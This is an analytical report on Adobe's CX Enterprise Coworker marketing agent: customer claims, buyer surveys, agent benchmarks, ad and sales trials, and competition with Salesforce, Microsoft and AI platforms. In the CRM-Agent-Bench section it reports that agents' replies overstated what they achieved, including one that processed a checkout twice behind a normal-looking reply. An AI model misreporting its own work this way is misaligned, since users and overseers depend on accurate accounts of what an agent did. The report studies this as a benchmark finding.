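"60% faster" could mean that a campaign takes 60% less time to launch, or that the team gets through 1.6 times as much work a day. If a launch used to take 20 days, it would now take 8 days in the first case and 12.5 in the second. The onboarding figure is also unclear, because it may count delays without measuring how long they lasted. A company that went from ten short delays to four long ones would have 60% fewer delays but could still lose just as much time.

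Adobe also doesn't say how many customers "some" means, or whether the same ones achieved all three results. If 3 customers in 10 cut their launch time by 60% and the other 7 saw no change, Adobe's statement would be true but the average cut would be 18%. Adobe had plenty of customers to choose from. It told investors on 11 June that more than 150 large companies had joined the early adoption programme, but it gave no measured results for them in its prepared remarks.

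The blog post doesn't give a baseline either. A customer might have compared its first Coworker campaign with last year's average, or with a campaign that went unusually badly. Companies also tend to simplify their processes when they install new software. A bank that cuts its approval steps from six to three will launch offers sooner with or without an AI agent. To separate the two effects, Adobe would need to compare teams using Coworker with similar teams that simplified their approvals but didn't use it.

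None of the three figures measures sales or errors. In the voucher example, a faster launch would have sent the offer to the wrong 600,000 people sooner. Adobe tells users in its instructions for Coworker Campaigns to "always check outputs before sending", and any estimate of the time they save should subtract the time they spend checking.

The figures may come from Projects rather than Chat, because Adobe attributes them to Coworker handling exceptions, maintaining long-running programmes and coordinating launches between teams. Adobe doesn't say whether any of these customers worked from ChatGPT or Claude.

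### Customers' results

On its Coworker site, Adobe gives more specific examples, but doesn't name the customers.

| Customer, as Adobe describes it | Work | Before | With Coworker | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global financial services organisation | Creating campaigns | 116 days | 5 days | Target |
| International airline | Launching campaigns | 5–7 business days | Under 24 hours | Target |
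| Major payments and card provider | Delivering offers and campaigns | 60 days | 10 days | Stated as achieved |
| Fortune 500 technology company | Building a journey | 5–6 weeks | "Minutes" | Stated as achieved |

The first two rows describe what the customers hope to achieve. The payments company's result is the most useful because it gives a time before and after, but Adobe doesn't say how many campaigns it covers. The technology company may be comparing two different things, since the five weeks to build a journey probably includes meetings and approvals, while "minutes" probably refers to Coworker's first draft.

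The sources that name customers don't include measured results for them. In July, Patience reported that dozens of pilots were running and that financial companies such as American Express and Wells Fargo were moving fastest, but he gave no measured results for either company. Neither Adobe nor Patience says whether American Express is the "payments and card provider" in the table.

Adobe also built demonstrations around Marriott, Ulta Beauty, ServiceNow and Heathrow Airport for its London conference. A demonstration can show that Coworker can do a job, but not how often it succeeds when nobody has prepared the data. Pilots aren't proof of success either, since only about a quarter of companies' AI trials have ever reached production, according to a figure Adobe cited at the same event.

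Other named companies have described using Adobe products, but not Coworker. *Colonial First State showcases martech modernisation* (iTnews, 2026) covers an Australian pension and investment company that uses Experience Platform and Journey Optimizer. Higginson, Randall and Bellamkonda (2026) reported in *Adobe Targets the Next Phase of Customer Experience* that the most prominent examples of financial returns at the Las Vegas conference came from the online shops of Ulta Beauty and Dick's Sporting Goods. Coworker wasn't yet on sale, and the three analysts, who work for Info-Tech Research Group, wrote that it could reduce the effort of moving between systems "if it performs as described".

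Users have had almost six months to publish their own accounts, but none seems to have published measured results. Large companies rarely disclose how long their campaigns take or how many mistakes they contain, so this is only weak evidence that Coworker fails.

### What buyers worry about

Many companies are unsure whether AI is reliable and whether it pays. In the first half of 2026, Patience's firm, Futurum, surveyed 820 people who make decisions about AI platforms. The most common challenge was reliability and hallucination (an AI stating something false as if it were true), which 55% named, and 43% named uncertainty about measuring business value, according to Futurum Group's *Adobe’s CX Enterprise Coworker Raises the Stakes for Agentic AI*. The two groups can overlap.

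In the same survey, 55% said they measured AI's success by productivity, while only 39% reported an increase in revenue. Adobe's own figures also measure speed rather than revenue. When Adobe (2026) announced that Coworker was on general sale, it quoted Anjul Bhambhri, one of its heads of engineering, as saying that many organisations struggle to turn AI adoption into "measurable business results".

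The survey covered AI platforms in general, so it can't show whether Coworker is reliable. It also records what people worry about, which may differ from what goes wrong. The article then says that Adobe engineered Coworker to address the reliability problem, but cites no test. An earlier article by the same analyst, Futurum Group's *Adobe CX Enterprise Coworker Aims to Disrupt Agentic AI in Customer Experience*, is more cautious and says the proof will have to come from large deployments in regulated industries.

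Analyst firms such as Futurum sell research and advice to technology vendors as well as buyers, and Futurum also advertises a service that promotes its research for clients. This makes its praise for a particular product weaker evidence, though it is no reason to reject the survey figures.

### How reliably agents do similar work

A benchmark gives several AI systems the same tasks and scores the results. None of the recent public benchmarks for this kind of work includes Coworker. They test language models with ordinary tools, whereas Adobe adds its own skills, company definitions and checks. Coworker could therefore do better than the tested models, or worse if Adobe uses a weaker one.

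**Answering questions about campaigns.** The test most similar to the reports in Adobe's tutorials comes from the Chinese technology company Tencent. *AD-Bench* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected 225 real requests from users of an advertising platform. Experts solved each one and recorded their steps, so the researchers could rerun them later to get a correct answer from current data. The researchers then gave the requests to ten language models, which could use nine marketing tools. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 76.9% correct on the first attempt, but its score depended heavily on the type of request.

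| Type of request | Example | Number of requests | Claude Opus 4.7, first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a figure | Total cost across all accounts yesterday | 31 | 96.8% |
| Filter or compare | Growth in cost from one week to the next | 111 | 82.9% |
| Combine conditions and make a judgement | Whether video and image ads both pass a threshold for clicks | 83 | 61.4% |

Claude Opus 4.7 failed on 52 requests. The researchers found hallucinations in only three of these. In 15 cases the model chose the wrong tools or used them in the wrong order, and in 15 it ignored something the user had explicitly asked for, such as a time range. Some failures involved more than one type of error. These mistakes can be harder to spot than an invented fact, because the figures in a sales report are real even if it covers the wrong month.

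**Changing records.** AD-Bench only tests analysis, but Coworker can also create audiences and edit journeys. In October, Salesforce published *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), which tests whether agents can change business records correctly. It has 555 tasks set in a simulated company with invented data, and another AI plays the user. An agent passes a task only if it meets every condition, which can include taking the right steps in the right order and leaving other records alone.

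The sixteen systems passed between 64.3% and 83.6% of the tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest. On the 21 marketing tasks, scores ranged from 61.9% to 100%, and two Claude models passed them all. This is encouraging for Coworker, but with only 21 tasks, each one changes a score by almost five percentage points. Preparing a whole campaign would also involve many of these tasks.

Agents can fail a task they have passed before. Over three rounds, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed an average of 85.5% of the 555 tasks, but it passed only 78.2% of them in all three. The second figure is more relevant to a company that refreshes the same audience every Monday.

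Banerjee and colleagues also found that an agent's reply does not always reflect what it did. Grading four of the systems on their replies alone overstated their success rates by 10.5 to 11 percentage points. In one case, the reply looked fine, but the agent had processed a checkout twice and left the customer with 310 loyalty points instead of 155. A marketer who uses Coworker from ChatGPT mainly sees the reply, so it makes sense to check an important audience in Adobe before using it.

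On the 165 tasks that included a prohibition, such as not changing a protected record, the systems obeyed it in 91.2% of attempts but completed the whole task correctly in 66.8%. So Coworker's governance checks could work perfectly and still leave a marketer with an unfinished or incorrect customer journey.

**Using MCP.** *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models in July on 750 tasks that used tools from 121 MCP servers. A model had to succeed in three separate attempts to get credit for a task, and the best model got credit for 51% of them. The average success rate across all models was 39% for tasks that needed one or two tools, 23% for three or four, and 13% for five or more.

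These scores probably understate what the models can do. The models worked with recorded responses from the servers, so they failed if they tried a valid approach that wasn't in the recording. People who reviewed one model's results agreed with the automatic grader 74% of the time, and most disagreements involved attempts the grader had failed. The strongest models also scored 7 to 8 points higher when they had to succeed only once.

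The drop on longer tasks could favour Coworker for AI platforms over the separate MCP servers, because the AI platform's model may need to make only one request. But Adobe's agent would then have to handle the long sequence of steps itself. There is no public comparison of the two routes.

Benchmarks in this area also go out of date quickly. *MCP-Persona* (June 2026) tested agents that use people's personal apps through MCP. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an accuracy below 50%. By October, Banerjee and colleagues were testing Claude Sonnet 5.

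### Advertisements and sales

A correctly built campaign can still sell nothing, so researchers have to test the work on real customers to find out whether AI improves the results.

In one such experiment, *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), some people made advertisements with another person and others with an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers ran the ads on the social network X for 20 days, and people saw them about 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. Overall, the two kinds of team did equally well on clicks, cost per click and the time people spent reading the advertised document.

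The comparison of click rates behind that result covered 1,962 ads, averaging roughly four clicks each, so a small advantage for either side would have been hard to detect. The AI could still be useful even if it gave no advantage in clicks, because a company could save staff time if one person with an AI can make ads as good as those of two people.

The researchers also used an AI to judge the ads. It rated the human-AI teams' text higher and predicted more clicks on their ads, but that advantage didn't show up on X. This is a reason for caution about the synthetic audiences Adobe demonstrated with GenStudio, although Adobe's system may work differently from a single AI judge.

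A follow-up experiment, *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), looked at how well an agent's personality suits the person working with it. The 1,258 participants made 7,266 ads for a think tank's annual report in 40-minute sessions, and the researchers ran 1,152 of the ads on X. Everyone worked with an AI, so the experiment can't show whether AI helps. It suggests that two companies could get different results from the same agent because of the people who use it.

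Both experiments resemble Coworker's content work in GenStudio more than its work with audiences and journeys. The participants wrote text and chose images for one organisation, and didn't have to find the right customers in a large database or get a lawyer's approval.

The strongest recent evidence on sales comes from a different kind of agent, Javo, which talks to shoppers on a company's website. From May to September 2026, Javo's maker randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to see no agent, Javo, or an agent that used a general-purpose model. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports that revenue per visitor was 10% higher with Javo than with no agent, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.1% to 14.9%.

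Tannenbaum works for the company that sells Javo, so he has an interest in the result. But unlike Adobe's figures, the trial has a stated number of sites and visitors, a randomly chosen comparison group, and a measure of revenue. Coworker doesn't talk to shoppers, so there is no reason to expect it to raise revenue by the same 10%. The trial mainly shows that a vendor can measure how its own marketing agent affects sales.

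### A trial that would answer the question

A company could test whether Coworker works by randomly assigning similar campaigns to teams with and without it. Suppose a retailer has eight marketing teams that each launch about ten email campaigns in six months. It would pick four teams at random to use Coworker, then assign the campaigns at random so that neither group gets all the easy ones. All eight teams would keep their usual Adobe applications and follow the same approval process.

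Alibaba did something similar with its customer service staff in 2024. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes how the company gave an AI assistant to a random subset of 5,940 new employees for four weeks. Nobody had the assistant in the four weeks before, so the researchers could compare the groups at the start. Alibaba gave it to everyone the day after the trial ended. A retailer could promise the same to the four teams that have to wait.

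The retailer would need to measure both how many days a launch takes and how many hours staff spend working on it. A 20-day launch might consist of 4 days of work and 16 days of waiting for approvals, and Coworker could shorten the wait without reducing the work, or do the reverse. The hours should include time spent writing prompts and checking and correcting Coworker's results.

To check for errors, reviewers who don't know which team prepared a campaign could inspect the finished audience, messages and journey in Adobe. They should record serious mistakes separately, because sending an offer to people who have opted out of marketing emails is much worse than a typo. The cost would include AI Credits, setup and staff time.

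The extra sales from each campaign are the hardest part to measure, because measuring them requires a comparison group, as with the bank's credit card offer. The retailer could send an offer to 90,000 customers and withhold it from 10,000 others chosen at random. If 2.3% of the first group and 2.0% of the second buy something, the campaign has raised the purchase rate by 0.3 percentage points, or about 270 extra orders.

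Even with 100,000 customers, chance could account for much of that difference. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 10 extra orders to about 530. One campaign is therefore far too small to show whether Coworker's version sold more than another team's. The retailer would have to combine the results of all 80 campaigns. It should also compare total sales per customer over the six months, in case the teams with Coworker use the time they save to launch more campaigns.

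The same design could test the November release. Two of the four Coworker teams would use it in ChatGPT and two in Adobe's own interface, which would show whether ChatGPT's model introduces errors when it passes requests on. With only two teams in each group, the retailer could spot only large differences.

A company that isn't ready for a six-month trial can start with Adobe's free trial if it qualifies. The trial credits are enough to compare times and errors on routine reports, but not to measure sales.

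## Why is Adobe putting its agent inside other companies' products?

Adobe expects marketers to do more of their work in products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and it wants them to keep using its software when they do. In doing this, Adobe risks helping companies that already compete with it. Anthropic, for example, offers Coworker inside Claude but also makes a design tool whose release in April pushed down Adobe's share price.

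### Why chat windows threaten software companies

Many software companies charge by the seat, meaning a fee for each employee who can sign in. Suppose a retailer pays $1,000 a year for each of 50 people to use an analytics program, and 35 of them only look up sales figures. If those 35 could get the figures from an AI platform without seats, the retailer could cancel their seats and the software company would lose $35,000 a year.

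The software company could charge for the AI's requests instead. At 25 cents each, the hypothetical price used earlier for a Coworker prompt, it would need 140,000 requests a year to replace the lost $35,000, or almost 12 every working day from each of the 50 employees.

Adobe faces this problem most directly in creative software, where it sells per-user subscriptions to Photoshop and other programs. It licenses its marketing products Real-Time CDP and Journey Optimizer mainly by the number of customer profiles, so a retailer with ten million customers pays about the same whether its marketers work in Adobe's screens or in Claude. The danger in marketing software comes later, at contract renewal, because marketers who only see Claude may not object if their employer replaces the Adobe software behind it.

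Adobe made a similar argument in its June blog post on Coworker. It wrote that software companies used to lock their functions inside screens, and "if you couldn't click to it, you couldn't get to it". That worked while people did all the clicking, but now that AI can act, Adobe thinks software companies should ask how AI can use the software they have already built. Adobe's answer is to break large applications into small functions that any agent can find and use. CMOtech US, a trade publication, describes Coworker as "headless", meaning it can work without a screen of its own.

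The blog post advertises a product, so it is weak evidence of where the industry is going. But Adobe is taking the same approach with its best-known programs. On 10 November, Adobe (2026) previewed MCP connections that will let outside agents edit files in Photoshop, Illustrator, Premiere and After Effects on the user's own computer. A designer could give instructions in another company's chat window and then adjust the layers by hand in Photoshop. Designers would spend less time in Adobe's menus but would still need Photoshop.

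### Falling shares and rising revenue

Investors were already worried about AI when Adobe introduced Coworker. On 15 April, Adobe released an AI assistant for its creative software and said it would work with Claude (Nellis, 2026, *Adobe releases AI assistant for creative tools*). Two days later, Anthropic released Claude Design, an experimental feature that makes prototypes, slide decks and one-page documents from a text prompt. Adobe's shares fell 1.5% that day, and Figma's, another design software company's, fell 6.9% (TechCentral.ie, 2026, *Figma and Adobe shares fall after Anthropic releases design tool*).

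Adobe launched CX Enterprise the following Monday, with Anthropic among its partners. Reuters' *Adobe launches AI suite for corporate clients as competition heats up* (2026) described the launch as an attempt to fend off competition from startups such as Anthropic. Adobe's shares rose 2.2% that morning, but they had lost about 30% since the start of the year, during a wider selloff in software stocks.

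Adobe's customers seemed less concerned. TechTarget's *As Claude Design debuts, Adobe users -- and buyers -- shrug* reported that those at the company's Las Vegas conference were largely unmoved. But people who travel to a software company's conference tend to be committed customers, and Claude Design had been out for only a few days, which left little time for it to attract them.

The shares recovered over the summer and then fell again. CFi.CN's *AI竞争压力下Adobe股价显著落后纳斯达克* (2026), a Chinese report of 1 December, put them down 34.3% for the year and 21.2% over three months, which implies they were down only about 17% at the start of September. The Nasdaq lost 7.8% over the same three months, so a weaker market explains only part of the fall.

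Adobe reported record quarterly revenue in September, but its shares dropped before partly recovering. *Adobe posts record Q3 revenue, but CEO exit clouds outlook* (Holloway, 2026) attributes the drop to a soft forecast and a change of chief executive. Anil Chakravarthy, who in April promised outcome-based pricing for CX Enterprise, will succeed Shantanu Narayen. By 22 September the shares were down 32% for the year, more than those of other software companies, according to *Adobe Is Down 32% This Year* (Moadel, 2026).

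Adobe's results show little sign of the damage investors fear. The figures below come from StockStory's *ADBE Q3 Deep Dive* (2026), dpa-AFX's *Adobe Inc. Bottom Line Advances In Q3* (2026) and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Adobe Q3 2026* (2026).

| Measure | Third quarter of Adobe's 2026 financial year |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.76 billion, up 12% on a year earlier |
| Net profit | $1.827 billion, or $4.62 a share |
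| Operating margin | 34.8%, down from 36.3% |
| Annual recurring revenue | $27.5 billion |
| Recurring revenue from "AI-first" products | Up more than 150% |
| Revenue forecast for the fourth quarter | About $6.83 billion |

The 150% rise is hard to judge without the starting amount, and it doesn't separate Coworker from Adobe's other AI products. StockStory also disagrees with Holloway about the forecast, which it considers roughly in line with analysts' expectations.

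Investors may be right to worry even while revenue grows, because large companies often sign software contracts for several years. Customers who lose interest in Adobe's applications this year might not leave until 2028. CFi.CN lists disruption by generative AI and slower growth in recurring revenue among investors' main concerns. Other software companies have fared worse, including Fair Isaac, whose shares had lost 58.6% by the same date.

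### What Adobe gains from the AI platforms

蕃新聞 reports that Adobe wants to spare employees the effort of switching between tools by putting Coworker in chat windows they already use. This could also bring in new users. A regional sales manager who wants to know how many people opened last week's email is unlikely to learn Customer Journey Analytics, but might ask in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Adobe doesn't appear to have published how many people use Coworker this way, so it isn't clear whether Adobe is gaining users or only moving existing ones to other platforms.

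Adobe can also stay necessary when people work in another company's product instead of its own. ChatGPT can write a good email to lapsed customers, but it needs another system to identify those customers, leave out the ones who have opted out of marketing emails, and send the message. Coworker requires Adobe licences, so companies have more reason to keep them as Coworker becomes more useful in ChatGPT.

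A Futurum Group survey gives this argument some support. Of 830 decision-makers, 27% ranked data integration and application management as their top technology priority, compared with 17% for agentic AI. Buyers seem to care more about connecting their data than about the agents that will use it. However, they could also buy data integration from Databricks or Snowflake.

Direct income from Coworker probably matters much less to Adobe than protecting the contracts it already has. Adobe expects revenue of about $26.6 billion this financial year, so Coworker would have to bring in $266 million to add 1%. At the hypothetical $12,000 a year for a 20-person team, that would take about 22,000 teams, or roughly one at every brand that uses Adobe's business applications.

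Marketers might leave Adobe's own applications even if Adobe stayed out of the AI platforms. A retailer can copy its campaign results into a Databricks warehouse and have employees ask Genie about them. Adobe would then lose the visit to its application and have no agent in the conversation.

### What Adobe gives up

When marketers open an Adobe application, Adobe decides what they see first, so it can show them a new feature or suggest another of its products. In Copilot or ChatGPT, Coworker is only one of many tools. Adobe still tries to make its own interface attractive, and CMOtech US reports that each customer gets a version tailored to its business. Whether that brings people back depends on how much they need tables, charts and the detailed view of Coworker's work.

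Adobe also aims to become the central layer that coordinates AI in customer experience, according to Roche (2026) in *Adobe Advances AI-Driven Customer Journeys with CX Enterprise Coworker*. But when a user gives ChatGPT a job involving Adobe, email and a sales database, ChatGPT coordinates the work and Coworker handles only the part that ChatGPT passes to it. Customers who use Adobe's separate MCP servers don't need Coworker.

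Another worry is that the AI companies will learn which of Coworker's features are worth copying. Requests to Coworker and its answers pass through the AI platform. Even a company that never trains models on business conversations could count how often people use each tool. If thousands of marketers asked for reports on where customers leave a journey, the company would know that such a feature might sell.

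There is no public evidence that any of the five companies has used Coworker this way. Claude Design is the obvious candidate but a poor example, because Anthropic released it only ten days after Adobe Marketing Agent became available in Claude, which is too little time to learn from users and build a product. The two products also do different things. Anthropic could see without Adobe's help that companies make a lot of presentations, so keeping Adobe's tools out of Claude would hardly have prevented Claude Design.

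Open standards could also make Adobe easier to replace. 蕃新聞 cites unnamed industry observers who expect closed marketing suites to lose value as agents gain access to any system. MCP makes it simpler to add a competitor's tool beside Adobe's, but it standardises only the connection. To switch, a retailer with 300 audiences, 40 live journeys and years of consent records would still have to rebuild and test all of them in the new system.

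AI may eventually make that work cheaper too. One of Adobe's older agents already migrates web pages, and a competitor could offer a similar service to customers leaving Adobe. If agents could also move journeys and consent records reliably, the effort of switching would protect Adobe less than it does now.

A more immediate problem, according to Futurum Group, is that each outside system a company connects is another place where private data can leak, and heavy customisation makes it harder to apply the same rules everywhere. In its survey, 41% of organisations were trying to use fewer software products. Coworker might appeal to them if it makes several products feel like one, but some may also decide they need fewer Adobe products.

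### What the AI companies gain

AI platforms are easier to sell to large companies if employees can use them with the company's own data. Coworker lets marketers do that without OpenAI or Anthropic having to build a customer database. OpenAI and Anthropic may also earn money from Adobe, because the Marketo Engage version of Coworker runs on their models. A single request could bring in revenue from both the marketer's employer and Adobe.

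When Databricks launched Genie One in June, its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, argued that an AI that can't find a sales leader's next upsell has "a context problem", according to ITPro's *Databricks launches AI co-worker, Genie One*. Coworker could supply some of the missing context, such as which campaigns a customer has received.

But finding the next upsell is close to the cross-selling that Adobe uses to advertise Coworker. *Databricks launches Genie One AI coworker for businesses* (Mitchell, 2026) lists marketing staff among Genie One's intended users, along with finance, sales and operations. Genie One can also connect to data outside Databricks and automate workflows. A company that buys both products will have two agents that can answer many of the same questions.

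| Company | What it can gain from Coworker | Where it competes with Adobe |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Marketing work in Claude, and sales of its models to Adobe | Prototypes, slides and documents made with Claude Design |
| OpenAI | Marketing work in ChatGPT, and use of its models through Azure | Image generation |
| Google | Another business tool in Gemini Enterprise | Web analytics and design tools |
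| Microsoft | More reasons to pay for Copilot, and more use of Azure | Customer data and marketing software in Dynamics 365 |
| Databricks | Campaign data for questions asked in Genie | An agent for marketing staff, among others |

None of these companies depends on Adobe for marketing and sales tools. Salesforce, Adobe's main rival in this market, advertises close ties with three of them. It says OpenAI uses Salesforce's Agentforce 360 platform and Slack, which Salesforce owns, and that Anthropic relies on Slack as its main interface for collaboration. It also says Google is introducing Agentforce at YouTube, Waymo and Google Fiber instead of building its own alternative.

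These are a seller's claims about its customers, but they weaken the idea that AI will soon make business software unnecessary. If any companies could replace such software with their own models, these three should be among the first. They still seem to find it cheaper or easier to use another company's software.

### How Adobe's rivals compare

Adobe has many competitors in selling agents to businesses. Holmes and McLaughlin, reporters at The Information, found that nearly every established seller of business software had begun marketing similar general-purpose agents, and compiled a table of products from 16 companies. *Coworker, Not Copilot* (2026), from codecentric, describes how Glean, Snowflake, Databricks and Microsoft all adopted some version of the name "coworker" over one summer.

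**Salesforce** offers Agentforce Coworker, which its billing documentation still labelled a beta. By default, it searches only the customer records a company keeps in Salesforce, but administrators can add Slack or connect other sources through Data 360, Salesforce's data platform. It is therefore closer to a search assistant for sales and service staff than to an agent that builds marketing journeys.

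Salesforce prices Agentforce Coworker differently from Adobe's agent, which matters to frequent users. According to Salesforce's *Billing Considerations for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, employees with certain Agentforce licences can search Salesforce records and Slack without using credits. Salesforce charges by use for other employees, with separate categories for basic, standard and advanced prompts. A company can have both kinds of user, but unless it sets up permissions correctly, even the licensed employees will use credits. Data 360 sources use credits under either plan because Salesforce charges for processing and indexing the data.

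An analyst with a suitable Salesforce seat can therefore ask 50 questions a day about customer records at no extra cost. The same number of prompts in Coworker Chat would use 1,250 Adobe credits. Adobe's model is better for people who rarely ask anything, because their employer doesn't pay for an unused seat. Salesforce's model gives customers a reason to keep buying seats, although AI platforms may make seats harder to justify.

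Adobe was not early in bringing marketing data into ChatGPT. HubSpot, which sells mainly to small and medium-sized companies, introduced a ChatGPT connector in June 2025, ten months before Adobe announced its Marketing Agent beta there. HubSpot's first version was for researching customer records, a narrower job than Coworker's.

**Snowflake and Databricks** start from the data warehouse. According to codecentric, Snowflake renamed its Intelligence product CoWork and can offer it in Microsoft Teams and Microsoft 365 Copilot, while Databricks has brought Genie One to Excel and Google Sheets. Both companies also supply connectors for Adobe's Coworker. Their agents suit analysts who need to combine sales, finance and marketing data, but a marketer would still need other software to run a customer journey.

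### Is Adobe more open than Salesforce and Microsoft?

Adobe advertises an "open ecosystem", and some of the trade press has accepted the description. In the CX Today article *Adobe CX Enterprise Coworker – What Does It Mean for the Future of Enterprise CX?*, Walker (2026) wrote that Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot remain closely tied to their own companies' products, whereas Adobe emphasises working with other companies' products. The article appeared three days after Adobe introduced Coworker and before anyone could buy it, so it compared Adobe's plans with products already in use.

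Adobe has a good case that Coworker is "open" in the sense that it works in many companies' chat windows. It is available on five AI platforms, with three more to follow. But Salesforce also works with other companies' AI products. In October 2025, it announced with OpenAI that customers would be able to use Agentforce 360 from ChatGPT, and OpenAI's models can run agents on the Salesforce platform.

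Microsoft also looks more open than the comparison suggests. It hosts both of Adobe's agents in Copilot and lets Coworker use some of its customers' most valuable data through the Work IQ connector. Microsoft would be unlikely to do either if it wanted to keep customers inside its own products.

Adobe looks less open when you consider how much of its own software a customer must buy. A company that keeps its customer data in Salesforce must still buy the required Adobe licences to use Coworker from Claude. Salesforce has a similar bias, since its agent searches Salesforce records first and it charges credits for most other sources.

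The trade-press claim is too broad, though Adobe may still offer its marketing agent in more places than its rivals do. Adobe, Salesforce and Microsoft all let outsiders connect to their products, and each tries to remain the place where customers keep their data or do their daily work. Futurum Group asked in April whether Adobe's approach would force Salesforce and Microsoft to open their agent systems. Both were already working with outside AI companies, so Adobe probably deserves little credit for starting the change.

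### How investors and analysts responded

Investors showed little sign of reacting to the November announcement. PYMNTS's *Adobe Integrates Marketing AI Agent in ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) covered it the same day, and The Agile Brand Guide published Adobe's release the next day. Financial coverage that week focused on Adobe's wider problems. A German report of 5 November, *-25 % und jetzt auch noch das* (2026), covered a cautious new assessment from the bank Citi and noted that Adobe's new chief executive would start with senior posts unfilled.

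Adobe's shares were down nearly 28% for the year on 19 October, according to *Wall Street Has Its Eyes on Adobe* (Jadeja, 2026). By 11 November they were down about 31%, according to Insider Monkey's *Adobe (ADBE) Is Down About 31% This Year*, which included Adobe in a list of ten stocks whose price targets analysts had just cut. The announcement came between those dates, but so did Citi's assessment and Adobe's conference for creative professionals, so the fall can't show what investors thought of Coworker in ChatGPT.

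A small reaction from investors would make sense. Adobe had been describing Coworker as compatible with outside AI platforms since April, so they had had more than six months to take the plan into account. The announcement also gave no price, customer count or other detail that they could easily add to a forecast.

Industry analysts have focused more on whether Adobe has the right foundations. Liz Miller of Constellation Research told CX Today in April that an AI strategy takes more than "shouting that your AI can do things". In her view, Adobe had spent years on less glamorous work, including its customer data systems. Futurum Group asked in November whether Adobe could succeed in business AI without owning the best model. Adobe is betting that knowledge of a customer's brand and data will matter more.

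The 38 analysts who follow Adobe rated its stock a "hold" on average at the start of December, with a mean price target of $262.33, about 12% above the share price, according to CFi.CN. Adobe will report its fourth-quarter results on 9 December, after the American stock market closes, according to SmartArena's *Výsledky Adobe za štvrtý štvrťrok a fiškálny rok 2026*. The results will cover at most a few weeks after the November release, but executives could tell investors on the earnings call how many customers pay for Coworker and how many of them use it from outside Adobe's applications.
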